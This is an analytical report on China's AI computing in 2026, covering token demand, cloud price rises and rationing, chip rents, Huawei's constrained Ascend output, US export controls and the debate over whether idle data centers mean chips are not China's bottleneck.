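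Shanghai's platform has gone further, connecting more than 18 EFLOPS by July 2025 from telephone companies, cloud providers such as Alibaba and Baidu, and two distant centers in Xinjiang and Hunan. That is still less than a fifth of the 100 EFLOPS of AI computing that the city reported.

A computing network can help a small company find a cheap chip for a day of fine-tuning, but it cannot make Ascend chips run software written for Nvidia's or make a hundred small centers work as one large one. In April 2026, CAICT still listed mixed chips, slow networks and poor matching of supply with demand as growing constraints on the industry.

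## Did China still have a surplus in 2026?

In 2026 China ran short of the chips that run large AI models well, while older Chinese chips, remote computing centers and some newly finished data halls stood partly unused. Prices rose for most of the year and AI companies turned customers away, so the shortage is well documented. There is less evidence of the remaining surplus, and no agency seems to have published a national utilization rate for AI chips in 2026.

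### Demand for tokens

Daily AI use in China, which the government measures in tokens, rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration. Zhang (2026) reports these figures in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* and adds that no independent data could verify them. By June, daily use had passed 500 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

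China used about 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025 (a quadrillion is a million billion), according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). In September 2026 the China Telecom Research Institute, part of a state telephone company, forecast 100 quadrillion for 2026, nearly five times as many. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) links the growth to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps.

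That forecast looks low next to the June figure. If daily use stayed at 500 trillion tokens, July to December would add 92 quadrillion, on top of about 11 quadrillion in the first quarter. Either the year's total will easily pass the forecast, or the June figure covers more services than the forecast does. A jump from 140 to 500 trillion tokens a day in three months would be very fast even for this market, so a change in coverage is quite possible.

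The official total of installed AI computing rose by a little over a third in the first half of 2026, while daily token use rose fivefold. Putting idle chips to work may explain part of the difference, but tokens also became cheaper to produce. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said token prices fell nearly 60 percent between May and November. Agents also resend much of the same text to a model at every step, and the model can reuse its earlier work on that text with little extra computing. The computing people need therefore rose less than fivefold.

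### Higher prices and closed sign-ups

Chinese cloud companies had long competed by cutting prices. In 2026 they raised them, and several AI companies limited how much customers could use or buy.

The AI startup Zhipu was among the first. Its new model attracted so many users in January that it limited daily new subscriptions to its coding assistant to 20 percent of their previous number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. On February 12 it raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30 percent, according to *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026). It raised prices again by April, according to TrendForce's *AI Compute Prices Rise Across China* (2026).

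The large cloud companies followed in March. Alibaba announced price increases of 5 to 34 percent for AI computing from April 18, and Baidu announced increases of 5 to 30 percent. Tencent raised the price of one family of its own models by more than 400 percent, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026). It then raised its list prices for AI computing by 5 percent from May 9, according to CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026). Alibaba raised the prices of some of its model services by another 2 to 7 percent on May 15, according to GMT8 Press' *Rising Compute Costs Drive Industry Price Increases* (2026).

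Alibaba attributed its price increases to both demand and its suppliers' higher hardware prices, so the increases alone don't prove a shortage of chips. But a company with many idle chips has a strong reason to keep prices low, because renting out a chip cheaply earns more than leaving it idle. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI computing and storage prices by up to 34%* (2026) describes Alibaba's AI computing as limited, and the company was moving it toward services that charge by the token. Alibaba also raised prices for Zhenwu 810E chips from its subsidiary T-Head, so customers wanted at least some Chinese chips too.

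By April the limits were common. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes model developers and cloud companies that slowed their services and rationed access because demand exceeded the supply of chips. An AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to the article, which may contain errors, lists these cases:

- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant during the February holiday to save chips.
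- Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in the same period to free up computing for its models.
- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April and kept only a premium one, which often sold out.
- Tencent and Baidu set periodic quotas for heavy users.

The clearest case of tight capacity came in July, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K3 model on July 17 and stopped taking new subscribers two days later, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). The company said demand had come close to the limits of its GPU capacity. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

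Moonshot's pause would mean little by itself, because a launch can overwhelm any company for a few days. Seven months of limits at the largest Chinese AI companies are harder to explain that way. But these limits do not show that China was worse off than the United States. Anthropic also tightened its subscriptions in April, when it stopped covering outside agent programs that used very large numbers of tokens.

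### Rents for Nvidia chips

Rents are the most direct evidence on whether chips were scarce. Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese firm that reports metal prices, began publishing daily chip rents in July 2026. It collects prices by chip model, region and length of lease, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). Many of its figures are asking prices or single offers, not confirmed deals.

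The table shows what a server with eight H100 chips cost to rent. The 2026 figures come from Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a September report, and *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026).

| Date | Yuan per month | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the boom | about 180,000 | Market rent |
| March 2025 | about 75,000 | Market rent |
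| July 20, 2026 | 71,000 | One customer's budget |
| August 2026 | 75,000–76,000 | Four- to five-year contracts in the northwest |
| Early September 2026 | 85,000 | A batch of servers in the Shanghai region |
| September 21, 2026 | 82,500 | Average in the Shanghai region |
| September 21, 2026 | 90,000 | Budget for an order similar to July's |
| October 9, 2026 | 87,000 | One-year lease in the northwest |

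These figures describe different leases, so the best comparison is between the two budgets, which rose 27 percent in two months. Any increase is notable for the H100, which would normally lose value each year and which some buyers considered at least two Nvidia generations old. Rents were still less than half their peak.

By November 20 the firm's composite index was 16.5 yuan per hour for one H100 equivalent, or about 95,000 yuan a month for a server of eight. This does not show that H100 rents rose further, because the index also covers other chips, including the H20, which rents for more per unit of arithmetic than the H100 because of its fast memory.

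Part of the increase was worldwide, and American companies were short of chips too. Nvidia said in November that customers renewing multi-year leases on chips of the H100's generation were paying up to twice the original price. It also said rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its launch.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), B300 rents in the United States fell about 7 percent between October and late November, while one reseller said that Chinese rents had risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November. The two markets diverged after a US rule of November 16 restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centers.

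Purchase prices rose even faster. A server with eight B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025, 7 million in April 2026, over 8 million in June and about 22 million ($3 million) in early December. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the Chinese price at five to six times the American one, while Freedom Bunker's comparison gives 2.5 to four times because it uses higher American prices. The United States bans sales of the B300 to China, so part of the price covers smugglers' costs and risks, and the H100 rents are better evidence of demand.

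### Finished halls without chips

According to UDN, a July 2026 Goldman Sachs report said that customers were occupying new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were in short supply. There may be other causes, such as badly located sites, but the chip shortage makes an empty hall in 2026 weak evidence of low demand.

Suppose builders finish 5 GW of data-center halls a year and tenants fill each hall at a steady pace over 12 months. At any moment, 2.5 GW would be empty. If a chip shortage meant tenants took 24 months instead, the empty space would grow to 5 GW, even if no tenant canceled and no chip was idle.

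Data-center space was also available in some places and short in others. In September a data center in south China had finished two buildings with 8,000 cabinets, was offering cabinets for lease, and planned to reach 12,000 within seven months. At up to 20 kilowatts each, the first 8,000 could hold up to 160 MW of equipment. In east China, meanwhile, one operator's data centers were running short of space. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, with delivery premiums for liquid-cooled data centers and servers* adds that anyone planning a cluster of 100,000 chips there needed to arrange cabinets and power well in advance.

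The risk of empty data halls is largest in places like Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with 89 data centers in operation or planned. Developers have committed to about 15 GW of capacity in the area. Both figures come from the Financial Times, as summarized in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*. The data-center company VNET already runs a campus there with about 123,000 H100 equivalents on 221 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). At that ratio, filling 15 GW would take over 8 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times the official total for all of China in June 2026.

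### One site, reported four ways

The same facts can support opposite headlines. In a hypothetical finished data center with 100 MW of IT power, one internet company has leased all the space, filled 30 percent of it with chips, and runs those chips at full load day and night. At the VNET campus's ratio, the site holds about 17,000 H100 equivalents and has room for another 39,000.

| Measure | Result | How a news report could put it |
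|---|---|---|
| Space under lease | 100% | Data centers have sold out |
| Take-up rate | 30% | Most of a new data center is empty |
| Computing done, as a share of what a full site could do | 30% | China uses less than a third of its new capacity |
| Utilization rate of the installed chips | 100% | China has no computing to spare |

All four statements are accurate. The landlord would probably give the first figure, an official counting filled racks would give the second, and the tenant would probably give the last.

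The site's size would also differ between national counts. SemiAnalysis, which adds up finished buildings, would count 100 MW, while the IEA's figure for installed IT capacity would include 30 MW. In Chinese statistics, the site would add 40,000 standard racks, 12,000 of them filled, and lower the national take-up rate.

A second site could be full of the same chips but have work for them only 30 percent of the time. It would do as much computing as the first site, and a report could also describe it as 30 percent used, but its surplus would be idle chips rather than empty hall space. It would need more customers or better software. Delivering 39,000 more H100 equivalents to the first site would more than triple its output if the tenant had enough work for them, as Moonshot and Zhipu apparently did.

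Claims about China's "surplus" often blur this difference. The blogger kdwalmsley, in *"Experts" wrong again*, writes that China has a huge surplus of data-center capacity and that technology companies around the world are renting its excess computing. China may have had surplus halls, but that doesn't support the claim about renting, because customers who rent computing need working chips, and Chinese companies were rationing theirs.

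### The case that the surplus has gone

The strongest evidence that the glut of 2023 to 2025 had ended concerns Nvidia chips and large clusters. In early September, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month, well above the usual rent, for three months' use of an H100 server and found none available. Demand also reached the older A100, whose lowest rent in the Shanghai region rose 8.6 percent on October 9. By early December, a reseller in Shenzhen had no B300 servers to sell or rent and could offer only the H200, H100 and A100.

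There was also a market for Huawei's best chips. In September, the owner of 158 servers with Ascend 910C chips asked 66,000 yuan a month for each, close to the 69,000 yuan that a server with Nvidia's H800 cost on a one-year lease. Customers may not have paid the asking price, but an owner struggling to find tenants would probably have asked for less.

The Financial Times report on Ulanqab also concluded that oversupply was not a serious danger for China as a whole, because agents were increasing the need for computing so quickly that chip rents were rising. The same newspaper put the supply of AI chips to China in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand of far more than 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Customers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, so the true gap may be smaller.

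### The case that a surplus remains

Older and weaker chips did not share fully in the boom. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China was short of advanced computing while lower- and mid-tier capacity was underused. The article attributes this to incompatible software, weak coordination between suppliers and customers, and poor job scheduling. Much the same problems had left computing centers idle two years earlier.

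Rents for Huawei's older Ascend 910B support this account. In September a server with eight of them cost 13,750 yuan a month in western China and 19,500 yuan around Beijing, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 Western Average Price Rises, A100 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Adjusted Upward*. An H100 server in the west averaged 81,000 yuan. The 910B is much slower, so a fair comparison divides the rent by the speed. One version of the chip does 280 trillion operations a second at FP16, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *910B4 64 units 15,500 South China 5090 up 12%*, so eight of them do about 2.2 PFLOPS, compared with 7.9 for eight H100s:

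Ascend 910B: 13,750 yuan ÷ 2.24 PFLOPS = about 6,100 yuan per PFLOPS

H100: 81,000 yuan ÷ 7.9 PFLOPS = about 10,300 yuan per PFLOPS

Customers in western China were therefore paying about 40 percent less for the same rated computing power when it came from the Huawei chip. Part of that discount reflects the work of adapting software to the chip, and would exist even if every 910B were in use. The regional gap is better evidence of a surplus, since the same type of server rented for about 30 percent less in the west than around Beijing.

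Customers also paid extra to move these machines out of remote sites, since many wanted the chips but not the data centers that housed them. In east China, a 910B server that the renter could move to another data center cost about 20,000 yuan a month, a third more than one that the renter had to use over the internet.

Lease terms are further evidence for this. One supplier offered 64 servers with 910B chips at the same monthly price for one year as for three, which Shanghai Metals Market interprets as eagerness to sign long leases. A one-year H100 lease in the northwest cost about 15 percent more than the four- and five-year contracts signed there in August, though rents had risen in the meantime.

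Direct measurements are scarcer. The Strategist says that developers have halted several expansions, but its figure of 20 to 30 percent utilization for western data centers is undated and may describe conditions before the 2026 boom. Fang Lei's 20 percent estimate is from 2026, but it covers chips that customers have already rented, so it doesn't measure how many chips lack customers.

The case for a continuing surplus is therefore convincing for the older Ascend chips and for small, remote, often state-backed centers, though nobody has measured how much of their capacity is idle. Rents for Nvidia's H800 also fell about 9 percent between August and September while H100 rents rose, which Shanghai Metals Market attributes to customers moving to faster chips. The H800 still cost almost as much to rent as an H100 had in early 2025, so its falling rent suggests a shift in customer preferences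 more than a glut.

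## How many advanced chips can China get?

Most of the chips that ran short in China in 2026 were ones the United States restricts. Chinese companies can import the foreign chips that both governments allow, buy Chinese chips, buy smuggled ones, or use chips in other countries. Domestic factories were the largest source of chips inside China in 2026, adding around 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Huawei made about 880,000 of those, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Licensed imports added far less, partly because the Chinese government blocked most of the licensed chips.

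### Four years of rules and reversals

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 |
| October 2023 | The US extends the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China |
| December 2024 | The US bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China |
| April 2025 | The US stops sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
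| July 2025 | The US reverses the H20 decision, and Chinese officials soon discourage companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | President Donald Trump says Nvidia may sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | A US rule sets the conditions for H200 sales |
| August 2026 | China lets in the first H200s, in small numbers |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

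Until late 2025, Nvidia answered each US export rule with a slower chip it could still sell in China, and the US government then restricted that chip too. The government then approved the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for export to China. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. It has faster memory than an H100 but the same processing power, so each one counts as one H100 equivalent.

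Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the approval. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the country.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had lobbied for the change, arguing that keeping American chips out would help Chinese competitors. McGuire thinks Huawei is too far behind for that to matter and that H200 sales would mainly give Chinese AI companies the computing power they lack.

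### Legal imports

US approval put few Nvidia H200 chips into Chinese data centers. On July 14, 2026, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026) reported that week, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that Washington was licensing more buyers.

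By then, the Chinese government was restricting purchases more tightly than the US was. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US license covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

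By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 Nvidia chips each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to two unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If that is right, the chips Beijing was keeping out had about two-thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei makes in a year.

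The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of any plausible price. At $25,000 each, it would cover only 96,000 chips. Earlier sales cannot explain the difference, since Kessler had said in mid-July that very few chips had arrived even in Hong Kong. Either the sources overstated the stockpile, or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sold.

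A wish to protect orders for Chinese chipmakers explains why China refused to import the H20 and why Beijing held back most shipments of a much better chip that Washington later approved. It also explains the instruction to use domestic chips for inference. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that the H20 refusal was almost certainly a tactic to win approval for better chips, but Beijing's response after Washington approved one counts against this.

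In one scenario in McGuire's analysis, Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026, giving the country more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Probably fewer than 100,000 had reached the mainland by November.

On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, without explaining why. US rules still allow the sales case by case. Trump has also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

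Chinese companies can still buy weaker products that comply with US rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, listed at over $35 billion in total. McGuire puts the H200 at nine times the processing power that the US thresholds permit. If the RTX Pro 5500 stays under those thresholds, 3 million of them are worth at most about 330,000 H100 equivalents. At list price, the buyers would then be paying over $100,000 per H100 equivalent, more than Huawei's entire Horinger site cost per H100 equivalent. Companies with enough good chips would be unlikely to pay that much, unless the card's memory makes it more useful than its arithmetic speed suggests.

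### What limits Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It bases the 2026 total on how many chips each source of memory can support. The last column below splits Epoch's total of 880,000 H100 equivalents among those sources, using its estimate that an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. This implies that each of the older 910C chips is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100.

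| Chip | Number in 2026 | Where the memory comes from | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | about 40,000 |

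About a third of the chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory, and those chips provide more than 40 percent of the total computing power. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of this memory before the December 2024 export ban, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026. Domestic supply is growing from a small base. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and should reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026.

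Huawei designed its newest chips around this shortage. The 950PR has half the memory speed of the older 910C, but it suits the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request, because that stage is mostly arithmetic. Generating the answer requires repeatedly fetching the model's internal numbers from memory, so Huawei reserves the 950DT, which has faster memory, for that stage.

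*Escape Velocity*, by the technology analysis firm Futurum, puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory only one generation behind the leaders, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. They disagree about the memory's quality, but Huawei's immediate problem is quantity. Even first-rate memory from CXMT would go into only a few hundred thousand chips this year.

Processor manufacturing seems to be less of a constraint. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its chips have about half the transistor density of those Nvidia buys from Taiwan's TSMC. But Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that even millions of Ascend processors would use at most 20,000 of those.

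McGuire is less sure that SMIC can make large AI processors well. The 950 is slower than the 910C, which would be an odd choice for a company that could make the faster chip in volume. Epoch AI's explanation is yield, the share of chips that come out working. Defects land at random on a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one:

share that works = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

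If 70 percent of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimeters work, the formula gives a working share of 18 percent for processors of 665 square millimeters, about the size of each of the two processors in a 910C. For the 950, at 400 square millimeters, the share would be 35 percent. The 70 percent is an assumption, but at any similar defect rate the smaller design would produce about twice as much working silicon per wafer.

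Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished product, compared with about three months on similar TSMC lines, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. At that pace, chips from wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 would not be finished until 2027.

Huawei executive Xu Zhijun said in September that demand in China far exceeded supply, and that memory and optical parts were also scarce, according to UDN. The company has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a lack of components, according to the Russian business site Incrussia. The Straits Times reports in *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to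 make in 2026.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 6.75 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | under 4% |

The best-known version of this comparison is in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. These figures match McGuire's aggressive case, which is almost certainly their source. The paper presents them as a plain forecast, but McGuire's median case is lower, at 1 percent in 2027.

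Epoch AI's estimate is more independent, because it starts from memory supplies. It puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100 equivalents:

Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 = 0.88 million H100 equivalents

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 = 23 million H100 equivalents

0.88 ÷ 23 = 3.8 percent

At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share reaches 6 percent. Estimates of Huawei's chip count have differed widely before. For 2025, McGuire lists a US government figure of 200,000 and an industry range of up to 400,000, then doubles the top of that range to 800,000 for the aggressive case. That assumption looked generous a year ago, but Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now also 800,000, so the 2 million chips in McGuire's aggressive case for 2026 are not absurd either.

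Huawei's revenue forecast suggests that the estimate of 1.5 million chips may instead be too high. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). That is about $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. Cheaper models may lower the average considerably, and Huawei may have raised its prices and revenue forecast since then. If neither explains the gap, Huawei is making fewer than 1.5 million chips and its share is below 4 percent.

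Most of the people making these estimates have an interest in the answer. Anthropic wants tighter controls and competes with Chinese AI companies, so it gains if they get fewer chips. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire worked on the same comparison in 2024 as an official at the National Security Council, which coordinates US security policy. The McGuire analysis is subtitled with a call to keep the controls. Nvidia had the opposite interest while it was seeking permission to sell to China. In May 2026 Huang said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, which supports the case for loosening the rules. Epoch AI sells neither chips nor AI models.

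The dissenters mostly accept that Huawei makes far less than Nvidia but dispute how much this matters. The research firm Bernstein expects China's production of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast. That could happen even if Chinese output were a very small share of Nvidia's, because the forecast compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand. But it depends on how much demand grows, and in the first half of 2026 China's daily token use grew much faster than its chip supply.

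Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues that Huawei is narrowing the gap by building systems that join many weaker chips with fast optical links. Huawei plans clusters of up to 8,192 chips this year. Such systems can make better use of the chips Huawei has, but they do not give it more. Epoch AI found too little evidence from real workloads to tell how well the largest systems run.

The 4 percent figure, sometimes mistaken for China's share of the world's AI computing, leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side and other Chinese chipmakers, imports and rented chips on the Chinese side. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, so companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head would add about 220,000 H100 equivalents to Huawei's 880,000.

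### Chips that reached China against the rules

Both finished chips and parts have reached China despite the controls. The estimate used above for finished chips, 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, is Epoch AI's median. The Institute for Progress attributes about a fifth of its 4.6 million total for autumn 2026, or roughly 900,000, to smuggling. The difference suggests that about 250,000 arrived during 2026, but the two groups use different methods, so the real number could easily be half or double that.

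Court cases show that individual schemes can be large. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At about $300,000 per eight-chip server, that would be nearly 70,000 chips, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Prices suggest that smugglers cannot meet demand. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier.

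Access to foreign parts matters as much as access to finished chips, because many chips counted as "domestic" rely on Taiwan and South Korea for the parts that are hardest to make. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules. Each 910C chip uses two, so these would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, nearly twice Huawei's total output in 2025. The estimate of smuggled memory is weaker than the others because Epoch AI derives it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

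Together the channels give a rough total for the computing added inside mainland China in 2026:

| Source | H100 equivalents added in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | about 880,000 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | about 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips | about 250,000 |
| Licensed H200s | under 100,000 |
| All four | about 1.4 million |

The government's figures support this total. They show that AI computing grew by about 600,000 H100 equivalents in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of 1.2 million, and they probably miss some smuggled chips. The table omits the RTX Pro 5500 orders because no source reports how many cards have arrived.

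### Chips in other countries

US rules have long covered sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere, but they did not cover renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, had advised that a cloud company providing computing power exports nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

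Estimates of how much rented cloud computing adds to the computing inside China vary by a factor of two. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding over 60 percent. ChinaTalk's April estimate implies at least 50 percent, and the Institute for Progress's figure of about 1 million rented H100 equivalents implies 28 percent. No cloud company publishes how much it rents to Chinese customers, so all three estimates rely on assumptions about those customers' share of the business.

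Rented chips raise China's share of the world's computing by use but not by location, and the Institute for Progress's numbers show the size of the effect. Of the world's 44 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, 4.6 million would be 10 percent, China's share by use. Without the rented million it would be 8 percent, the share by location. (Both are a little too high, because the world total kept growing until the autumn.)

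Chips that Chinese companies own abroad would add to China's share by ownership as well as by use. At the end of 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. ByteDance and Tencent could have built the first ones with their H200 allowances, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, but Nvidia's halt to shipments makes that less likely.

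The United States moved against renting in mid-November 2026. The new rule, which BIS (2026) announced, requires a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100:

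1,979 trillion operations × 8 bits = about 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

A company could still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model, but training Llama 3 took about 16,000 H100s. The limit applies to linked data centers as a group, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a large job among them. The rule also covers firms that train models on a Chinese company's behalf (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

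The rule also covers chips already in place. Operators that serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the rule took effect on November 19 as scheduled, the deadline is in mid-February 2027. Suppliers also need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that reports its shipments. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) attributes this requirement to the higher risk that chips sent to those countries end up in China.

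The rule has a large exception for the recommendation systems of social media companies and online shops. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users, and regulators would have to check that it did not use them to train language models.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At Epoch AI's price of $40,000 for a B300, that equals 1.1 million to 1.6 million chips, each more than three times as fast as an H100. The true number would be lower, because the revenue includes networking equipment and the rule also affects non-Chinese customers. But even a third of that total would exceed Huawei's output for 2026. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue, because other customers are waiting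 for the same chips.

It is uncertain whether the rule will hold. BIS had asked Congress for a law extending its powers to remote access. The House passed such a bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it by May. A data-center operator could argue in court that BIS needs the law to regulate remote access, as its request implied. China's commerce ministry has threatened unspecified countermeasures (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

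## Does idle capacity show that chips are not the limit?

Some people argue that China already has all the computing it needs, because it has a quarter of the world's data-center capacity and much of that sits idle. They conclude that more chips would only add to the idle capacity, so American export controls achieve little.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, came close to arguing that chips are not China's limit in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "They have plenty of compute already," he said, describing Chinese data centers "sitting completely empty, fully powered." He argued that a country with so much electricity could make up for slower chips by using more of them. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as saying a year earlier that "export control was a failure."

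Hsu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. Hsu thinks China is now limited mainly by electricity, data centers, cooling, networks and the skill to put AI to use.

The strongest version of the argument is that China has spare chips and spare power, and that enough slow chips can do the work of a few fast ones. On this view, a ban on the fastest chips makes Chinese developers spend some extra money and use some extra electricity but doesn't stop them from doing anything.

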